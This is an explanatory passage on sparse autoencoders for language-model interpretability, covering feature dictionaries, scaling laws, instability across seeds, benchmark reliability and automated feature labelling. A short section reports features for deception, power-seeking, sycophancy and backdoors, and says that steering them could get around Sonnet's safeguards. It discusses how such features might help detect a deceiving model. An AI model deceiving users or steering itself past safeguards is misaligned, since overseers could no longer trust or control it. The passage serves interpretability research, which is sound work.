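A one-layer transformer can learn little beyond shallow patterns in text, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people used. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. The share of dead features rose from about 2 per cent in the smallest dictionary to 65 per cent in the largest.

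The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include references to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. It had the highest average activation of any feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. These responses make it hard to explain the feature as a detector for a particular string of words.

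To steer Sonnet, the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest natural strength, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the direction can push the output towards the bridge, but weaker evidence about what the feature does at natural strengths, which are at most a tenth as high.

A feature for errors in code shows how careful testing can narrow down a label. It responded to the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python, so it might have been detecting typing errors or problems specific to Python. But it also responded to the same mistake in C and Scheme, and it did not respond to "rihgt" in an English sentence. Division by zero and invalid inputs activated it as well. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a wide range of programming errors, though probably not all of them.

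With this feature set to three times its maximum activation, Sonnet produced an error message for code that had no error. At minus five times the maximum, Sonnet responded to faulty code with the output that correct code would have produced. In one case it also rewrote the faulty function correctly, but that result depended on small details of the prompt.

Another feature responds to functions that perform addition, whatever their names. It is active on "bar" if `bar` adds two numbers or calls another function that does, but not if `bar` multiplies. When the researchers raised its strength while Sonnet was working out the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Sonnet answered 3 and described the function as returning a sum. Without any intervention, when Sonnet worked through code that did use addition, the researchers estimated that this feature was among the ten that contributed most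 to the answer.

Few of the features corresponded to neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82 per cent had a correlation of 0.3 or less with every neuron in the preceding layers. The Golden Gate Bridge and code-error features were hand-picked examples, and Templeton and colleagues had no good way to measure sensitivity for such abstract concepts, because an unbiased test would need a representative sample of, say, all code errors. As in the one-layer transformer, rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries, and even the largest dictionary was incomplete.

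### Features related to safety

Some of Sonnet's features concern ways an AI system might cause harm, including deception, seeking power, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), bias, bioweapons and backdoors in software. Changing the strength of such features changed Sonnet's output and could get around its safeguards.

Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to infer much from the existence of these features. A model needs to represent lies to summarise a novel about a liar, but that does not mean it lies to its users. They distinguished between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. Finding a deception feature and steering with it do not show that the feature can be used to detect deception. For that, a developer would need to show that it becomes active when the model is deceiving someone and stays inactive when the model is only reading about deception.

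Investigators could still start with the features. If a model gives a suspicious answer, they can check whether features related to deception were active and test what happens when they remove those features. But because the dictionary is incomplete, finding no active deception feature would not be much reassurance.

### How much do larger dictionaries help?

Gao and colleagues studied this on GPT-4 and smaller models of the same family, using the residual stream five-sixths of the way through. They fitted a formula to the reconstruction error of TopK SAEs with different numbers of features, $n$, and active features, $k$:

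$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

The Greek letters are fitted constants, and an error of 1 is no better than guessing the average activation. With their values for GPT-4 and 32 active features, the formula becomes approximately

$$L(n, 32) \approx 1.49\, n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

A dictionary with 131,000 features then has an error of 0.42. Making it 128 times larger, with 16.8 million features, reduces the error by less than a third, to 0.30. The first term keeps shrinking as dictionaries grow, but halving it takes about 70 times as many features. The other 0.20 would remain even with an unlimited dictionary, and allowing 128 active features lowers it only to about 0.18.

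Gao and colleagues had not expected such a floor. One explanation they offered is that activations also contain another kind of structure or, at the extreme, unstructured noise. An SAE loses nothing by leaving out noise, but if the remainder is structure that GPT-4 uses, larger dictionaries of the same type will never capture it. The formula can't distinguish between the two, but GPT-4 made much poorer predictions when it ran on the 16-million-feature SAE's reconstructions, which suggests that at least some of the missing information mattered.

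The team also tried measures other than reconstruction error. One was how widely removing a single feature affected the scores for upcoming tokens. In GPT-2 Small, removing an SAE feature had an effect equivalent to changing 10 to 14 per cent of the scores, compared with 60 per cent for removing a single slot of the residual stream. Larger dictionaries generally did better on these measures, but changing the number of active features had mixed results.

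The results for GPT-4 were harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues reported that many randomly chosen activations of its features did not yet fit a single clear meaning, though they hoped that better methods and larger dictionaries would help. They had also used passages of only 64 tokens, which may be too short to show much of GPT-4's interesting behaviour.

### What researchers can use now

OpenAI released its SAEs for GPT-2 Small but only a viewer for the features of the large GPT-4 SAE. Outside researchers who want to run their own experiments need an open language model and SAEs trained on it. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of SAEs for the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Llama Scope provides SAEs for every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen-Scope, released in 2026, provides them for Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

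*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, December 2025) covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, with about 16,000 or 256,000 features each. Each model also has residual-stream SAEs with a million features at four depths. The suite also includes transcoders for every layer and crosscoders that span several layers.

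Gemma Scope 2 also includes SAEs for chat models. McDougall and colleagues further trained each base model's SAEs on the chat version's responses to real user prompts. This matters for safety research because behaviours such as refusal occur mainly in chat models. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) demo lets anyone explore safety-related features of the 27-billion-parameter chat model in a web browser. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, however, the Google DeepMind team said it had given lower priority to fundamental research on tools such as SAEs.

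The "millions" of features in the title of the June 2026 paper by He and colleagues on Qwen3 are spread over many dictionaries. For Qwen3-1.7B, each dictionary has about 16,000 or 65,000 features. With three sites in each of 28 layers, the larger dictionaries alone contain roughly 5.5 million. Many of these features presumably represent the same concept at different layers, so the total is not comparable with Templeton's 34 million features at one layer. Coverage is also uneven, since in the first nine layers of Qwen3-8B the SAEs cover only the residual stream. When the paper appeared, the team planned to release the weights in the following months.

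Training SAEs at every layer shows where the method works poorly. In Qwen3-1.7B, reconstructions of the residual stream preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did markedly worse in the next few, and then gradually improved. Reconstructions of attention outputs generally reduced performance more than those of the residual stream or the MLP. Testing only one layer could therefore make the method look better or worse than it is.

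He and colleagues also used their features to steer Qwen3 towards refusing requests, including harmless ones. To find candidate features, they took an example in which an assistant declines to help with hacking and chose the features that were often and strongly active on the words of the refusal. Steering with selected features made refusals more likely. But the test counted any response containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so it could not distinguish a feature for refusing from one that merely makes the model apologise.

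A trillion-parameter model is about 37 times the size of Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in Gemma Scope 2. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active features fixed, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. The error also fell more slowly for larger models as the dictionaries grew. If that pattern continues, a trillion-parameter model would need a much larger dictionary than Gemma 3 27B to reach the same error.

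## Are the features parts of the model or products of the method?

Training an SAE always produces a dictionary, whether or not the language model contains separate parts that match it. Researchers picked the persuasive examples, such as the Arabic script and Golden Gate Bridge features, by hand. If features in general are the model's own units, a larger dictionary should add new features to those in a smaller one without splitting them, a second training run should find the same features as the first, and a trained SAE should easily outperform one built from random directions. SAEs have had trouble meeting all three expectations, although the most common features have met them much better than the rest.

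### Splitting and absorption

When Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionaries, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) split into three narrower ones, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting. The larger dictionary may only describe the same thing in more detail, but the split doesn't show whether the model has one base64 unit or three.

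Absorption does more damage because it leaves gaps in a feature that looks reliable. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "snake", so both apply to "snake". If their directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, their sum has length $\sqrt{2}$. A single snake feature that points along this sum can therefore replace both on that word, with a strength of 1.41 instead of a total of 2. This lowers L0 from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty by 29 per cent without changing the reconstruction.

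Training thus favours a "starts with S" feature that activates on "sun", "seven" and "sailor" but not on "snake". Every passage that activates it fits the label, so an analyst who reads only those passages won't notice the exception.

The same saving can lead an autoencoder to combine two concepts in one feature when neither is a special case of the other, so a larger dictionary may have less basic features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can give each of the nine combinations its own feature, such as "blue square", so that only one needs to be active at a time.

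### Incomplete and divisible dictionaries

Leask and colleagues asked whether any size of SAE yields canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Adding a feature should reduce the smaller SAE's reconstruction error if it carries new information, and increase the error if the smaller SAE already captures that information, because the reconstruction then counts it twice.

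Features from the larger SAE that had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller one tended to reduce the smaller SAE's error when added to it, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. Of the larger SAE's 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart among the smaller one's 768, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's squared error was 2.70 when that feature was inactive and 3.29 when it was active. This gap was twice as large as the larger SAE's.

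To see whether features could be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. The parts resembled the features of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2.

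This is good evidence that many features have interpretable components, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 has no separate Einstein unit. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and even a separate Einstein direction might lie close to those for science and Germany.

### Two runs, two dictionaries

If an SAE discovers features that are already in the model, its random starting weights should not matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP in Pythia-160M. The SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

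Features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to make the average similarity as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the directions, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of features met both conditions. When they compared nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, two training runs shared 30 per cent of their features.

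The unshared features were harder to label on average, but some were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when the feature was active. The feature matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A single training run evidently misses some features that people would find meaningful.

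The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training, and it was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries found that more than 90 per cent of features were shared. Using the same seed can also distort comparisons between layers. Google DeepMind used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that this helped another team find matching features in neighbouring layers.

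Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the features that do not reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either almost all of them or almost none. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, probably because the dictionaries were smaller and only the directions had to match.

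Removing stable features from the reconstruction harmed it far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio that roughly compensated for the unstable features' lower activity. Unstable features also tended to be more superficial. Automatic labels mentioned substrings for 39 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent of stable features.

Even so, the unstable features of different runs covered much the same region of activation space. A three-dimensional example shows how this can happen. One SAE might use the three axes as its directions, while another uses

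$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

These directions are also at right angles to one another and cover the same space, but none has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any axis. The two SAEs would share no features by the usual standard. Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the disagreement between seeds is of this kind. If so, SAEs find real regions of activation space but divide some of them arbitrarily, which is a problem for anyone who wants to label a single feature or steer with it.

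The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. By 25 million tokens, reconstruction quality was generally very close to the reference, but the features still differed. On Gemma 2 2B, the share of a BatchTopK SAE's features that matched the reference, by Paulo and Belrose's standard, was 2 per cent at 5 million tokens, 17 per cent at 25 million and 29 per cent at 50 million. For an SAE with an L1 penalty, the share rose from 28 to 47 per cent over the same range.

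Even these figures may be too high. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights, which would make agreement easier.

### Tests against random networks and known directions

A convincing label doesn't prove that a feature reflects something the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues recount that in 2025 Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that automatic labelling could produce plausible labels for the SAEs' features. Such a transformer has learned nothing from text, but its activations still depend on the tokens it receives, so a feature can respond to a particular word simply because that word was in the input.

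Artificial data built from known directions provide a stricter test. In Conjecture's 2022 experiment, SAEs recovered nearly all of the true directions when there were two per dimension. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 32 per dimension (3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions), with about 20 active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and L0.

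When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67 per cent of the variance, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did almost as badly. When some directions were much more common than others, as some concepts are in real text, all four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

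The test is harsh in one respect, because random directions overlap about four times as much in 100 dimensions as in 1,600. But TopK's near-perfect score shows that the simpler version could be solved. The other designs failed, which could not be seen from their respectable reconstructions. TopK's success may not carry over to language models, where Paulo and Belrose found it less stable than older designs.

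### What SAEBench measures

Researchers studying real language models can only test whether features make possible what good features should. The standard collection of such tests is SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025.

| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How well the model predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions |
| Sparse probing | Whether a probe can identify a concept, such as a profession, from one or a few features |
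| Automatic interpretability | Whether a language model can use a feature's label to predict where the feature is active |
| RAVEL | Whether changing features can move Paris to Japan in the model's answers while its people still speak French |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing features for gender, say, corrects a probe trained on data in which all the doctors are male |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the features for one class harms the probe for that class and leaves the others alone |
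| Absorption | How often other features take over cases that belong to a concept's main feature |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing the features for a topic removes the model's knowledge of it and little else |

Korznikov and colleagues used several of these tests to compare trained SAEs with three partly random versions. The first had fixed random feature directions. In the second, called "soft-frozen", training could change the directions, but only if each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had fixed random encoder weights, so training could change only its thresholds and directions. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

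| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of one-feature probes | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automatic interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. That is a small difference for a test meant to show whether an SAE has found meaningful features.

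But no single baseline matched fully trained SAEs on every test. The paper's main comparison uses whichever baseline did best on each one. Across two models and three layers, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

The baselines are also only partly random. Where the directions were fixed or nearly fixed, the encoder could still learn when each feature should be active. A feature with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a random direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction at right angles to the random one, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 could reflect a great deal of learning. The experiment shows that the tests discriminate poorly, but Korznikov and colleagues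 call their findings "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Chanin (2026) audited the tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* In one check, Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. The standard deviation was 0.2 per cent of the average score for a newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, but 23 per cent for TPP with 50 features removed.

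SCR and TPP had worse problems than noise. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, as if training made the SAEs worse. On artificial data with known features, Chanin compared 35 trained SAEs with a perfect one built from those features. At SCR's standard setting, 11 of the 35 outscored the perfect SAE. With 500 features removed, SAEs that had learned more accurate directions tended to get lower SCR scores (correlation −0.64). Chanin advises researchers to stop using both tests.

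Sparse probing tracked the true quality of an SAE fairly well, but it stopped distinguishing between SAEs that still differed in quality. When probes could use 16 SAE features, they reached 99 per cent accuracy on single known features for nearly all the trained SAEs, although the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Automatic interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so Chanin could not check them against known features.

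Small differences between designs are especially hard to measure. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. On ordinary one-feature probing, a different variant scored best with each seed. Many claims that one SAE design improves on another rest on differences of about this size, measured with a single seed.

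### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that we should expect much of this instability even if models do have basic units. They start from the linear representation hypothesis and call its concepts "atoms". They assume that each activation contains only a few atoms and that the atoms' directions are distinct enough to be separated. If the atoms also occur in enough combinations, the set of atoms is essentially unique. Any smaller dictionary that fits the activations exactly must use at least twice as many features on some inputs.

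Real SAEs are probably much smaller than the full set of atoms and fit only approximately. For these, Peng and colleagues prove that an SAE with $m$ features and a suitable L0 recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_{(j)}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs that contain the atom, $p_{(j)}$ is the share for the $j$-th most common atom, $M$ is the number of atoms and $C$ is a constant. The sum covers all the atoms too rare to be among the top $m$. A larger dictionary makes this sum smaller, so more atoms qualify, starting with the most common.

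The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, a dictionary 100 times as large is guaranteed to recover only about 10 times as many atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than guaranteed.

The theory has testable consequences. Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. About 70 per cent of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger one. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features. The directions that PCA found mostly had no match, which makes it unlikely that the SAEs agreed only because the datasets were similar.

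They also predicted that a general feature lost to splitting would return in a large enough dictionary. A feature for the prefix "a" behaved this way. In the smallest dictionary, it was active on 96 per cent of inputs beginning with "ab". With 2,048 features, this fell to 24 per cent because a separate "ab" feature had taken on part of the "a" direction. With 131,072 features, it rose to 95 per cent. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had as many active features as the largest, so too low an L0 was probably the main cause.

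This is a serious answer to the argument from splitting. An SAE may learn combined features such as "blue square" when it has too few active features to represent colour and shape separately, in which case we can learn little about the model from them. This explanation also fits the other evidence on frequency. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active features were the most likely to recur across seeds, and the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial data found the common directions first.

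It is unknown whether the result holds for chat models. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers for uses such as search, whereas a chat model writes a reply token by token. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next place to test their predictions. Even if a feature recurs in many SAEs there, it could describe a regularity in the activations that the model never uses.

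The theory's guarantees are also weakest for rare concepts. Examples of a model deceiving its user are presumably rare in the text that SAEs train on, so a feature for such deception could be among the last to appear.

### Circles and missing variance

Some concepts may not correspond to single directions at all. Engels and colleagues, whose work Leask and colleagues cite, found a group of GPT-2 SAE features that together place the days of the week on a circle. If Monday is day 0, day $n$ sits at

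$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{7}\right)$$

Tuesday and Sunday are equally far from Monday, so they have the same first number, and both numbers are needed to represent the order of the week. An SAE can cover the circle with several features, but there may be many equally good ways to divide it, and training with different seeds could easily produce different divisions. Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary features can trace such shapes if their strengths vary together, and they found small groups of features that do so for dates and colours. Both descriptions can fit the same activations. Choosing between them would require evidence about how the model's later layers use the circle.

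SAEs also leave part of every activation unexplained. The fully trained SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested explained 81 to 89 per cent of the variance, depending on the model and layer. The rest could include the noise or unknown structure that Gao and colleagues suggested for GPT-4, as well as concepts too rare to be in the dictionary.

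## How does a language model label features, and how good are the labels?

The usual way to label SAE features began as a way to label neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short label for each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters), and they scored every label. In most later work on SAEs, one model also writes the label and another uses it to make predictions that researchers can check.

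### Explain, simulate, compare

Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on tens of thousands of short passages and recorded each neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 passages on which that neuron was most active, as a list of tokens, each followed by the neuron's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4 then wrote a label such as "days of the week".

GPT-4 then had to predict the neuron's activations from the label alone. For each token, this simulator gives a probability $p(k)$ to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the simulated activation is the weighted average:

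$$s = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k\,p(k)$$

The label's score is the correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the simulated ones $s_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

Suppose a passage has five tokens, with real activations of (0, 0, 8, 0, 2) and simulated activations of (0, 1, 9, 0, 0). Both lists have an average of 2. The products of their deviations from that average sum to 52, and the squared deviations sum to 48 for the real activations and 62 for the simulated ones. The score is therefore $52/\sqrt{48 \times 62}$, or about 0.95.

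That score is excellent, even though the simulator missed one of the two tokens on which the neuron was active. Predicting the 2 correctly would have raised the score only to 0.99. Strong activations dominate the correlation, and the choice of test passages gives them even more weight. Bills and colleagues scored each label on ten passages, five with very high activations and five chosen at random, where most neurons are barely active. A neuron might respond strongly to "Monday" and weakly to all dates. The label "Monday" would score well, although it misses most of the tokens on which the neuron is active.

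*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes a more direct test from the same work. The researchers replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL was running and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They compared this with the change caused by replacing the activations with the neuron's average. The test took a lot of computation, so they mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

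Few neurons got good labels. OpenAI's announcement of the same name reported more than 1,000 with a score of at least 0.8 and said that the "vast majority" of labels scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 1,700, or 0.6 per cent of the neurons. Scores were lower in deeper layers and fell sharply when OpenAI's team tried to label neurons in larger models. GPT-4's labels were also worse than labels written by people.

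The choice of neurons as units may be part of the problem. In another experiment, Bills and colleagues started from random directions in layer 10 and alternated between labelling a direction and adjusting it to fit its label better. These directions reached an average score of 0.72, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favours the directions, because the researchers had optimised them for the score. But it showed that the same layer could contain units that are easier to label than its neurons.

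### Cheaper scores

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, which takes a lot of computation for a dictionary with millions of features. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million features of GPT-2.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) simplified both the writing and the scoring of labels. To write a label, Llama 3.1 70B read 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with markers around the active tokens and their activation strengths listed after each passage. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200. The paper scored each label only on whether it could separate text that activates the feature from text that doesn't. SAE features are inactive on nearly every token, so correctly judging whether a feature is active captures most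 of what there is to predict.

In detection, a language model reads a feature's label and several whole passages, then picks the passages that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model decides whether they are the right ones. The two tests can score the same label differently. For example, a feature might be active on the word "return", but only in text about investments. The label "the word 'return'" would do well on fuzzing because it identifies the right token. It would do worse on detection because it also fits passages about returning home.

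Surprisal scoring measures how much the label helps a language model predict a passage $x$. If $z$ is the label and $\tilde z$ is a fixed placeholder, the gain is

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z)$$

and it should be larger for passages that activate the feature. Embedding scoring turns the label and the passages into lists of numbers with a small model and checks whether the label lies closer to the activating passages.

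Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 81 labels. The costs below are for 100 test passages per feature. Llama 3.1 70B was the scorer for every method except embedding.

| Score | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | not stated | 0.34 |
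| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |

With so few labels, the order of the top three is uncertain. But fuzzing and detection appear to match human judgments about as well as simulation does, and they cost much less.

The labels vary widely in quality. Paulo and colleagues printed labels for a sample sentence without selecting them for quality. The label "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. The label "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which covers most English nouns, scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing. Guessing would score 0.5 on either test.

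Choosing which passages to show the explainer involves a trade-off. Labels based only on the strongest activations were concise and good at ruling out inactive passages, but they were less accurate on weak activations. Tests that use only the strongest activations would miss this drop in accuracy. Labels based on the whole range of activations covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to be informative. Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those by the less capable Llama 3.1 70B, and both were similar to labels written by a person.

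### Training models to write labels

Transluce, an AI research lab, still used simulation but made it more efficient. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each neuron needed two labels because its activations can be positive or negative. One neuron has its most negative activations on passages about places in the Pacific Northwest, while the passages with its most positive activations include one about East and West Coast beers.

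Their most effective step was to generate many labels and keep the best. For one neuron in the last layer, four of the five candidate labels, such as technical terms and particular capital letters, scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth, word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

Scoring that many candidates required a cheap simulator, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict activations directly from a label. They then generated 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons and trained GPT-4o-mini to produce the labels that scored highest. With the trained GPT-4o-mini making 25 attempts at each label, the whole project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

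On 100 neurons, the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's labels scored 0.55. The expert could also see scores and revise, but made only about three attempts per neuron, so some of the automatic labels' advantage probably came from more attempts. The scores also depend on the simulator. With an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator, they fell to 0.38 and 0.34. Both are well above the average of 0.15 that Bills and colleagues reported, but they used neurons from a different model and passages from different data.

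Choi and colleagues warn that training on a score from their simulator could favour labels that people find less clear, because the simulator could learn links between wording and activations that mean nothing to people. They had also scored labels mainly on the strongest activations, and users of their tool found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

Researchers can also train a model to label its own features. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models could learn this with a little fine-tuning. A model's labels for its own features were better than those from other models, including more capable ones, which suggests that it can use information about its internals that the others lack. Other researchers have trained models to describe a whole activation at once.

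### Labels as precise claims

A label that is wrong in places can still be a useful hint, but an engineer who wants to edit a model, or a safety team looking for deception, needs to know how often it is wrong. Huang and colleagues therefore took 300 of the highest-scoring labels for GPT-2 XL neurons and treated each as an exact claim that the neuron is active on everything the label covers and on nothing else.

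For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. The neurons were active on only 64 per cent of these examples. One neuron labelled "color-related words" was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". The researchers also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated each neuron, and the labels fit only half of them. The test was strict, because even the slightest positive activation counted, but these labels were the top 0.6 per cent, with scores of at least 0.8.

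Huang and colleagues give an example of how an inaccurate label can get a perfect score. A neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The error affects the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If 1 passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of that is about 1 in 200. Writing test sentences from the label exposes the error immediately, because about half of them will contain "2001".

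Some labels are too vague to test. More than 30 per cent of those in the OpenAI dataset contain the phrase "related to". The label "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover toppings or all Italian food, and "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether question marks count. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better than English for labels. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) similarly uses a structured language instead of free prose.

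### Do the scores hold still?

Researchers often use label scores to argue that one SAE design is more interpretable than another. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, checked whether the scores are stable enough for that. They labelled features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changed one part of the procedure at a time, and compared the scores that each feature received. Their measure is the intraclass correlation,

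$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

which is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between features. At 1, each feature always gets the same score. Near 0, a feature's score in one run says almost nothing about its score in the next. They treat anything below 0.5 as poor. The table gives Pythia first and Apertus second.

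| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

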